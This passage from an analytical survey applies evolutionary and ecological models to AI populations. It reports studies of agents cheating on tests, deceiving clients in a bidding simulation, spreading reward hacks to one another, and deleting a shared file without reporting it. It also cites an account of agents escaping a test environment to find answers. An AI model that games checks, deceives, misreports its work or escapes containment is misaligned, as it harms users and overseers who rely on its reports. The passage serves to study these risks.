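Selection in this example can't raise the average forever. Without any cuts, C would eventually displace the others and the average would stop at 10 percent. It could rise further only if a new model cheated more than C.

The equation holds whatever the causes are, so it does not show whether cheating made C popular. C may be popular because it is cheap, for instance, and just happen to cheat as well. The equation also cannot be used to predict the next round unless someone knows that the fitness values and the developers' methods will stay the same.

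### How much real models differ

Selection can act only on differences, and current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated while working as an agent on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

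| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The spread among Google's models is nearly as wide as that across the whole table, so a model's developer alone predicts the trait poorly.

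The rates depend on what counts as cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, counts any action that goes outside the permitted scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule. The institute uses a language model to search the records of each run for such actions, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss some.

Gray Swan's figures supply the z in Price's equation but not the f, so they don't show the direction of selection. That direction may depend on the kind of copying. If customers who read the tracker switch from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra, selection lowers the average rate of cheating. But InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Anyone can fine-tune these models, while outsiders can't access the weights of closed ones. Among derived models, then, the parents that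 cheat often may well have the most offspring.

Selection for one trait can also spread other traits that tend to occur with it. The same article describes an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If cheating and more serious misbehavior usually occur together, a market that rewards high scores could spread both without anyone wanting either.

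### Programs that design their successors

In the three-model example, developers decided how successors would differ from their parents. AI systems now do a growing part of that work. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks how selection would act if AI systems did all of it.

In this model, possible programs form an endless tree. A root program proposes successors, each with a certain probability, and every successor does the same. People don't influence the designs, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and this allocation is the program's fitness. No branch leads back to an earlier program, whereas mutations in DNA are usually small and can reverse.

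The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that selection raises average fitness if offspring are exact copies. The result follows from the Price equation with fitness itself as the trait. Average fitness then rises by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. For models A, B and C, it would rise from 1.16 to 1.19 in one round.

Programs that redesign themselves don't produce exact copies, so the theorem doesn't hold for them. In the simplest case, each program in a single line designs one successor slightly less fit than itself. Fitness then falls forever, because there are no competing variants to select from.

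Average fitness can also fall when there is competition. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2, but the successors it can design, and all their descendants, have a fitness of 0.5. A rival and all its descendants have a fitness of 1. If the two lines start at equal size, the first is twice as large as the rival's after one round, equal after two, and half as large after three. The rival's line eventually takes over, and average fitness falls from 1.5 to 1. Harris calls the factor by which a line multiplies per round in the long run its lineage exponent, which is 0.5 for the first line and 1 for the rival's.

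Biologists call a related effect survival of the flattest. A very fit organism whose mutants are mostly feeble may lose to a less fit organism whose mutants do nearly as well as their parent. In Harris's version with two traits, a fitness peak as wide as a typical mutation loses 62 percent of its advantage to mutation, while a peak ten times as wide loses about 10 percent. The wide peak can therefore win even if it is half as high. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the prediction.

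Harris then finds a condition under which fitness does rise, which he calls η-locking. At least a fixed fraction η of every program's offspring must be locked copies, which have the same fitness as their parent and produce only copies of themselves. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that the tree can reach.

Suppose η, the share of offspring that become locked copies each round, is 10 percent, and the highest reachable fitness is 2. The unlocked part of a line that keeps redesigning itself can then multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per round. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.9 multiply by 1.9 and eventually crowd it out. Without locking, a good design could disappear as soon as its successors turned out worse. A weaker condition, that each program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, sets a lower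 bound on long-run growth but allows average fitness to rise and fall indefinitely.

A model's released weights resemble a locked copy, since they stay the same however often people copy them. But their fitness changes as customers' needs change and hosts retire old versions, whereas a program's fitness in Harris's tree never depends on the date or on its competitors.

The result about deception adds the assumption that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving its evaluators. Under locking and limited fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values. If two programs each earn 10 through capability and one earns 1 more through deception, the deceptive one multiplies 1.1 times as fast. Starting from equal numbers, it outnumbers the honest one by 117 to 1 after 50 rounds, even though deception accounts for only one eleventh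 of its fitness.

Much depends on the assumption that capability and deception are independent, so a program can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. If a program lost two points of capability for the one point it gained by deceiving people, selection would remove deception. Harris also leaves out how evaluators respond. A real evaluator who discovers a trick stops rewarding it, and the trick's contribution to fitness drops to zero or below.

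Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for fooling people. He concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Gray Swan's agents did this, so the proposal may replace deception with cheating. That could be an improvement if cheating is easier to detect. But Harris also points out that a population's average fitness is poor protection when a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

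### Training on what people prefer

People already select among the outputs of models, often without thinking of it as selection. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens as this loop repeats in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

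They give every output x a reward r(x), which stands for how much people like it. Shown K outputs, a person picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If K is very large, the share of output x in the next model is

new share = old share × e^r(x) / (average of e^r).

This is the selection step of the Price equation, with e^r as fitness and single outputs, rather than models, as the units of selection. No developer has to measure the reward or even know what it is.

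Suppose half of a model's pictures are bright and half are muted, and that people who see one of each choose the bright one three times out of four. If they choose from random pairs, 62.5 percent of the chosen pictures are bright. A model trained only on the chosen pictures then produces more bright ones, and after five rounds of choosing and retraining, the bright share is about 95 percent. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward keeps rising until only outputs with the highest reward remain. As in Fisher's theorem, the gain in each round depends on how much the outputs still differ in reward, so the gains shrink as those differences do.

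Developers deliberately tune chatbots to people's ratings with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises the reward but penalizes moving far from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, for very large K, t rounds of picking and retraining have exactly the same effect as this method with a penalty of strength 1/t. Casual picking can therefore change a model in the same way as deliberate tuning, and after ten rounds the equivalent penalty is a tenth of what it is after one.

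Adding real data limits the effect of selection. If developers mix in an equal amount of original pictures in every round, the bright share settles at about 62 percent. The proof guarantees that the model stays near the real data as long as there are fewer than 1/(K − 1) curated examples for each real one. For Midjourney, which offers four choices (K = 4), that means fewer than one curated picture for every three real ones. The limit is lower for larger K because choosing from more options makes selection stronger.

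In an experiment on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the team generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model generated almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, some classes still crowded out others because the classifier was more confident about them. With two real images for every curated one, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

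Attackers who select the data are harder to restrain. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers chose images to steer the model away from what users wanted, and including a limited share of real data did not prevent this. People's tastes may also shift as they see more model output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses that case and identifies the risks as drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity.

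None of these experiments concerns deception, but the same arithmetic applies. If readers can't tell a confident invention from a fact and prefer the confident version, their choices favour invention, just as they favoured bright pictures.

### Competing for an audience

Competition adds pressures that a single judge does not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists selection pressures among seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky. These pressures come from training and from the people who choose which agents to deploy and use. The report warns that competitive settings could favour dispositions such as dishonesty, aggression and spite, particularly when selection rewards doing better than others. For example, an agent that gives up one point to make its rival lose two lowers its own score but gains a point relative to the rival,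 so selection on rank would spread this behaviour, while selection on absolute scores would remove it.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how competition for approval affects honesty. They instructed two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write truthful sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, voted for one. In one method, the team fine-tuned the model on the versions that got more votes. In the other, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the voters had thought of both versions.

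The team then compared the trained and untrained models on new items and had GPT-4o check the texts for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, where the gain is the trained model's share of wins above 50 percent:

| Task | Model | Gain, in points | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
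| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The abstract gives more dramatic pairs of numbers for sales and elections, but those pairs combine results from different models or training methods.

False content rose in five of the six rows. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description had not mentioned silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But the link between success and dishonesty is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Llama became both more popular and more accurate on social media, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with hardly any gain in sales.

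Selection among outputs can't explain the largest increase either. Keeping one of two versions can at most double the share of any kind of text, even if that kind wins every vote. But when El and Zou trained Qwen only on the winning posts, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.0 percent, a factor of 2.4. Unless the training posts happened to contain far more disinformation than the test posts, fine-tuning must have done more than make the model copy the winners, and that part of the rise counts as inheritance in Price's terms.

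The audience was a language model, which might like things that people don't, so El and Zou showed people pairs of sales texts from Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent), which is good evidence that the gain in persuasion is real. This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them, and those claims can't have been the main reason, because only 2.6 percent of pitches contained false content.

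### Agents that revise their own strategy

In El and Zou's experiment, developers changed the weights, but agents can also change their behaviour by rewriting their own instructions. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evolving Deception*, using a simulated market called the Bidding Arena. Each of its 50 scenarios has a client with a job to offer and two bidders with private profiles that list their true abilities, costs and speed. The client sees only what the bidders say. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor who knew the profiles and counted false claims.

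The bidders came from six models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. After a session, an agent reviewed what both sides had said and who had won, drew a lesson from it, and rewrote its own strategy. When nothing in the instructions mentioned deception, one revision had these effects on the average of the six models:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
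| Turns that contained deception | 48% | 63% |

Deception was nearly universal before any revision, and the main change was in how much of each conversation was deceptive. The agents' notes suggest that much of the deception was deliberate. When they revised without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent.

The paper's claim that deception beats honesty has weaker support. When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini won every bid, but it was still deceptive by the paper's own measure. It deceived in only about 40 percent of turns, yet made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four after unguided revision. The paper is therefore comparing two styles of deception, and its results don't show how a truthful bidder would have fared.

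Strategies that the researchers had steered towards deception also transferred better to new jobs. With these strategies, Gemini and Qwen won every bid in nine unfamiliar scenarios, while Qwen won 67 percent with its honesty-guided strategy. With only nine scenarios, the difference for Qwen comes to three bids.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. To test that, one would add a few honest bidders to a population of deceivers and see whether they gain ground over many rounds. In the Bidding Arena, each agent revised its strategy once, and no agent left more successors than another. All the change therefore happened within lineages, and the selection term in Price's equation is zero. The experiment shows what an agent learns when its goal is to win and nobody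 can check its claims. The client also had no memory, whereas real clients leave reviews, withhold payment, and seldom rehire a bidder who promised the impossible.

Agents can also learn to cheat by watching others get away with it. In that case, cheating spreads through imitation rather than because cheaters leave more successors.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In all these studies, somebody does the selecting, whether users picking pictures, voters picking posts or clients picking bidders. A dispute in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, is about whether this will continue. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished two kinds of selection there in 2026. Under breeder selection, people decide which AI systems reproduce, as a dog breeder does with dogs. Under ecosystem selection, systems spread according to how well they survive and copy themselves, without a person deciding.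 Müller and colleagues warn above all about ecosystem selection, drawing on digital evolution experiments such as Tierra.

The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra in 1990 with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. The copies shared the memory of a simulated computer, random errors occurred, and when memory filled up the system deleted old and faulty programs. Ray specified no goal. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that could not copy themselves and instead ran their neighbours' copying instructions. Because they were short, they multiplied quickly. Some full-length programs then evolved resistance to these parasites, and others used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

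Tierra is strong evidence that exploitation can arise among self-copying programs without anyone intending it, but it is weaker evidence about AI models. Its programs were tiny, so a random error had a fair chance of producing something that worked, and a copy took almost no resources. A large model needs expensive hardware to run, and random changes to its weights mostly make it worse.

In a later experiment, Charles Ofria tried to prevent digital organisms from evolving faster replication in Avida, a similar system. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent, so he was selecting as a breeder does, but only for behaviour in the test. Replication rates levelled off and then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared. When Ofria varied the inputs,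 organisms evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck.

Maarten Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues that AI is domesticated, not feral, an idea he had developed with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by people with foresight, who can select for docility as breeders did with dogs. They thought it isn't clear that selfish traits would win even in a ruthless market, since customers don't want selfish products. They did agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how likely AI is to escape supervision and how much control people have in the meantime.

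On present evidence, Boudry's comparison to domestication better describes how models reproduce. People pay for the training, hardware and hosting of every model in this survey, and they can stop paying. But domestication is less reassuring than it sounds. Broiler chickens bred for fast growth often have leg problems, which no breeder wanted. El and Zou's voters also acted as breeders, and false claims still became more common. Models also have many breeders with different aims. A company that withdraws an open-weight model can't recall the copies, and some developers on Hugging Face already relicense derived models, apparently against the terms of the parent model's license.

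Agents that earn or steal the money for their own hosting and start new copies without a person's approval would be clear evidence for Müller and colleagues' view. So would a line of models that keeps spreading after its developers and the main hosting companies have tried to remove it. A single escape from a test environment would not be enough, because selection needs copies that keep making copies of themselves. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a security test. That was a serious case of cheating, but the report doesn't describe the agents leaving copies of themselves behind.

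Evidence that people can breed a trait out would support Boudry's side. Cheating rates should fall from one version to the next on tests that the developers have not seen, and also in derived models that the original developer does not control. Customers should move away from models with bad records. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and tests new releases as they appear, which guards against the mistake Ofria made and will in time give a series of rates for successive versions. Calculating both terms of the Price equation would also require data on how much people use each model and how many other models they build from it.

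## Invasions by new models and new habits

A new trait is most easily lost when very few models have it. In ecology, an invasion occurs when a newcomer that starts out rare increases in an established community. It can fail even if the newcomer would thrive once common. For AI models, the newcomer may be a model, a habit or a small group of agents, and what resists it varies from case to case.

### Growth when rare

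Ecologists use the invasion growth rate to judge whether a newcomer can spread. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the average growth rate per individual while the newcomer is rare and the residents are at their steady state. Suppose a grass would increase by 30 percent a year on bare ground, but the plants in a meadow take up light and water and reduce this by 20 percentage points. Its invasion growth rate is then 10 percent, so a few seedlings can become many. If the plants reduced its growth by 35 points instead, the rate would be -5 percent and the grass would die out.

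A rare newcomer hardly affects the residents, so the calculation of its growth rate can treat them as fixed. The rate therefore describes only the start of an invasion. Clark and colleagues warn that the species in a community may not all coexist in the long run, even if each can grow when rare.

Charles Elton proposed that diverse communities resist invasion better because they leave fewer resources unused and contain more enemies of the newcomer. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) combined 240 experiments on plants. Competition from native plants held newcomers back most, followed by herbivores and other above-ground enemies. Greater diversity reduced newcomers' growth and reproduction but not their survival, so it seems to slow invaders more than it keeps them out.

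The evidence beyond these experiments is mixed. According to *Linking disturbance and resistance to invasion via changes in biodiversity*, field surveys and experiments have given contrasting results, and diversity seems to act as a barrier at small scales. Besides fuller use of resources, it suggests that the barrier may arise because a diverse community is more likely to include one very strong competitor. *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community* reports that species grew from rarity in 71 of 75 combinations, regardless of the number of resident species. But those five species form a stable community, so they could probably invade one another.

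### Critical size

Under a strong Allee effect, a population grows only if it starts above a critical size. This effect may also arise among collaborating AI agents. It is named after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

The spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, shows the effect in the wild. In North America, females of this European species can't fly, adults live only a few days, and males find females by scent. Where moths are sparse, many females never mate. Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, used trap records from the edge of the moth's range in the United States to see which isolated populations lasted until the following year. In all 12 pairs of years, populations that covered a larger area were more likely to persist. Small patches lose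 too many moths across their edges. The critical area, at which half of the populations died out, was between 1 and 100 square kilometres in most places where the traps caught moths.

Under a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks when it is below a threshold size. A few moths released in a wood would fail to establish themselves, but a larger group might succeed. A negative growth rate when rare (the invasion growth rate) therefore shows only that a small introduction fails.

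### A new model's text in the training pool

Suppose a group of established models, the incumbents, all train on the same real data and on one another's output. A new model's text then enters their shared pool, and the newcomer itself learns nothing from them. Let λ be the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data, as in Wei and colleagues' network model, and let s be the newcomer's share of the synthetic data. Choose some feature of the output, such as how often an answer contains a list, and put the incumbents' original level at 0 and the newcomer's at 1. If the incumbents settle at x, their training mixture must also average x:

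x = λ(s + (1 − s)x) / (1 + λ), which gives x = λs / (1 + λs).

The general formula for a resting state that Wei and colleagues derive gives the same result. The incumbents move this fraction of the way towards the newcomer:

| Synthetic data per unit of real data (λ) | Newcomer's share of synthetic data (s) | Shift after one round | Shift in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
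| 9 | 10% | 9% | 47% |

After one round, the incumbents have moved toward the newcomer by a fraction of the gap equal to the newcomer's share of all training data. The shift then grows because the incumbents also train on one another's outputs, which now reflect the newcomer's influence. With no real data, they would eventually match the newcomer, however small its share.

Diversity among the incumbents does not reduce their shift towards the newcomer. The formula includes neither the number of incumbents nor the pattern of links between them. If they have different real data and each supplies as much text to the others as it takes from them, their average still moves by the same fraction. Their real data limit the shift. A developer who refuses the newcomer's text is only partly protected. With λ = 1, suppose half of the incumbents take 10 percent of their synthetic data from the newcomer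 and the other half take none, but all draw evenly on one another. Those that exclude the newcomer still move 2.4 percent of the way towards it, compared with 7.1 percent for the rest.

The calculation assumes that every incumbent fits its training mixture exactly, that all have the same λ and (except in the last example) the same s, and that the real data never change. It also takes s as given, so it predicts the effect of a newcomer but not whether the newcomer will spread, which depends on how many people use the new model and publish its output.

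In Liu and Han's experiment, Phi-2 did not pull the other models towards its way of writing even when it wrote most of the pool, so a model may not spread its habits just by producing most of the data. But Phi-2 was also learning from the pool, and the drift that all the models shared may have hidden any pull towards it. Small amounts of harmful data can also have effects out of proportion to their share, so averages can understate the danger.

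### A cheat that spreads from agent to agent

Habits can also spread without retraining, when agents read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this for reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

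Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed, or reported the problem, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each entry "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

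| What GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by others | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected in the record. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop it spreading if other agents can still read the code. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the code would stop the spread.

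An accepted cheat gives an agent both a method and apparent permission. The method alone has some effect: when lone agents saw working cheat code without information about its author, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Permission alone may matter more. When one sentence told lone agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen nobody else's work. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. The first teams also had this sentence in their instructions, and 33 percent of their agents cheated in the opening round, so the habit could start without an invader.

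Cheating also spread without a critical number of cheaters. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1. Three raised it only slightly further, to 100 and 94 percent. Beliefs may spread differently. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the spread of beliefs among agents has a tipping point, and that an established belief is harder to dislodge than to prevent.

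In Vaid's teams, warnings worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. When an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent still copied an accepted one.

### How far the habit travels

The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is weaker than the rest. Agents worked on one problem and then received a second one with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The habit depended mostly on the conversation in which the agent had picked it up.

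Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one agent was set to always cheat and 64 to always submit correct code. On one problem, where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds.

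Copying can't explain all of this cheating. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, at most 3 percent of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the 11 percent that cheated in the first round had not seen its code. They may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 percent of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Removing the planted cheater from such a network would therefore not have prevented the cheating. On the other problem used in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the result for large networks comes from a single problem.

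Honest agents also had no way to pass any of Vaid's tasks, so the cheat had no honest solutions to compete with. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that honest agents could solve. They trained some models until the models cheated, then passed code along chains in which each agent used the previous agent's passing submissions as examples. Over the full set of tasks, correct solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, where correct solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left.

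A rough calculation shows why the supply of honest solutions matters. Suppose a small share x of the passing submissions are cheats and each agent sees k of them. Its chance of seeing one cheat is about kx. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ, and an agent that sees no cheat passes honestly with probability u, the share of cheats changes in each step by a factor of about

kθ / u.

With k = 5 and θ = 10 percent, the factor is 0.6 if honest agents succeed 80 percent of the time, so the cheat dies out. If they succeed 25 percent of the time, the factor is 2 and the cheat spreads. The factor is an invasion growth rate, and honest solutions correspond to the competing plants in the meadow.

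### Would a mixture of models resist?

Models differ greatly in how readily they copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases, even though it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 85 percent of its submissions after seeing ten examples, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. So a model's resistance to one cheat doesn't reliably show that it will resist another.

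A mixed population could benefit from these differences. Suppose one cheat grows by a factor of 1.5 per round in a population of only model A and doesn't spread among copies of model B, while another cheat does the reverse. If half the agents run on each model and they meet at random, only half of an agent's contacts can copy any given cheat. Both growth factors fall to 0.75, so both cheats die out. Whether a cheat spreads depends on the share of agents that resist it, not on the number of different models. If a developer knew that one model resisted every cheat, using that model alone would be safer than any mixture. This resembles the ecologists' explanation that diverse communities do well because they are more likely to include one strong competitor.

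Nobody has tested this in Vaid's networks, which all ran on a single model. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) mixed models and found that this changed the spread of beliefs more than giving copies of one model different roles, but it did not measure resistance. A simpler defence may also be available. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on, and found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Harmful ideas also spread less than harmless ones.

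### When the agents themselves multiply

A population of agents can grow as well as change its habits. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka derive the critical size for collaborating agents from the balance of additions and losses. In each interval, N agents collaborate on one attempt to add members, which succeeds with probability p. A success adds κ new agents for every existing one, while a fraction μ of the existing agents drop out. The expected change in the population is

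N(κp − μ),

so it grows if p is above μ/κ. With a loss rate of 0.2 and a gain of 0.5, the critical success rate is 0.4. A hundred agents with a success rate of 0.3 would on average gain 15 members and lose 20. At a success rate of 0.5, they would gain 25 and lose 20.

A large group may reach the critical success rate even if a small one falls short. In the paper's main example, the critical rate is 20 percent and a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4 percent of its value, so 32 agents succeed about 12 percent of the time, and the group reaches the critical rate at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested groups of up to 16 would see only populations that shrink. Reliably detecting even the improvement from 16 to 32 agents would take more than 3,000 attempts at each size.

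Extrapolating from small groups can't safely replace testing larger ones, because a small change in how much collaboration helps can greatly change the critical size. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a security benchmark. The fitted benefit would put the critical size in the example between about 90 and 1,800 agents, depending on how much reasoning the agents were allowed. Each fit used only three data points, and the benchmark did not test whether agents could add members to their group.

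The critical size is just as sensitive to losses. If the loss rate in the example doubled, the critical success rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the critical size from 463 to about 1.7 million. The exact figure is unreliable so far outside the tested range, but it suggests that removing agents faster could be very effective. Growth may also stop by itself. If coordination becomes harder in large groups, in one version the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

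No data show that any existing population of agents is near such a threshold, but a test on a small group can't rule one out. The toy model can't show whether diversity gives resistance, because it keeps the mix of agents fixed as the population grows and uses the loss rate to represent everything that opposes the agents. A more varied group of agents might bring more skills to each attempt, or might find it harder to work together.

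## Cascading failures among systems that share models

In Vaid's networks, some agents cheated after seeing a neighbour cheat, while others found the same shortcut by themselves. Systems fail together for the same two reasons. A failure can spread from one system to another, as when an agent passes on a false figure and a second agent builds on it. A common cause can also affect many systems at once, as when a hundred companies use models with the same blind spot. Cutting the links between systems stops failures from spreading but doesn't prevent those with a common cause.

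### How far a failure spreads

Suppose that four systems depend on each system that fails, and that each of the four then fails with probability 0.2. A failure causes 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 further failures on average, those cause 0.64 more, and so on. Counting the first, the average total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

At a probability of 0.24, the total is 25. At 0.3, each failure causes 1.2 others on average, and the cascade can grow without limit. Even then, about 60 percent of cascades die out early because the first few failures happen to cause no others. A company could therefore see several small incidents in a row even though its systems are above the threshold.

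The example gives every system the same number of dependents, whereas real networks have hubs. In *Complexity and Fragility in Ecological Networks*, Solé and Montoya simulated removing species from three large food webs. When they removed species at random, hardly any others died out as a result. When they always removed the hubs, the species with the most links, half of the species died out as a result once 22 percent had been removed in two of the webs and 7 percent in the third.

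In *Network structure and biodiversity loss in food webs*, Dunne, Williams and Martinez (2002) extended the test to 16 webs of 25 to 172 species. A species died out once it had lost all its prey. Again, losing highly connected species did more damage than losing random ones. The effect depended on connectance, the share of possible links that exist. In the four webs with the lowest connectance, removing about a fifth of the species, most connected first, caused 60 to 100 percent of the species to die out. Webs with higher connectance withstood more removals. Most of them lost few further species at first, then collapsed quickly after removals of 20 to 30 percent at moderate connectance and 40 to 50 percent at high connectance.

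The number of links is an imperfect guide to a species' importance. In five of the webs, removing the least connected species did more harm than removing species at random. In the web of Skipwith Pond in England, the first nine removals caused no further losses, but the tenth took away detritus, the only food at the base, and the whole web collapsed. *Human disturbances affect the topology of food webs* likewise notes that losses near the bottom of a web generally cause more secondary extinctions.

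More links protected these food webs because a predator survives as long as it has any prey left. In the branching example, more links would make things worse because each one gives a failure another way to spread. Both effects can occur among AI systems. Suppose three models are each unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of one another. A service that needs all three is down about 3 percent of the time, while a service that can run on any one of them is down one millionth of the time.

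The removal experiments also apply better to running services than to training. If Alibaba withdrew Qwen, services that call it would stop, but models already trained on its output would keep working and would retain any flaws they had inherited from it.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

Share trading provides the best-documented cascade among interacting programs. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares plunged by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010). The staffs of two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the afternoon from trading records and interviews. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their final report, which gives this timeline:

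| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index |
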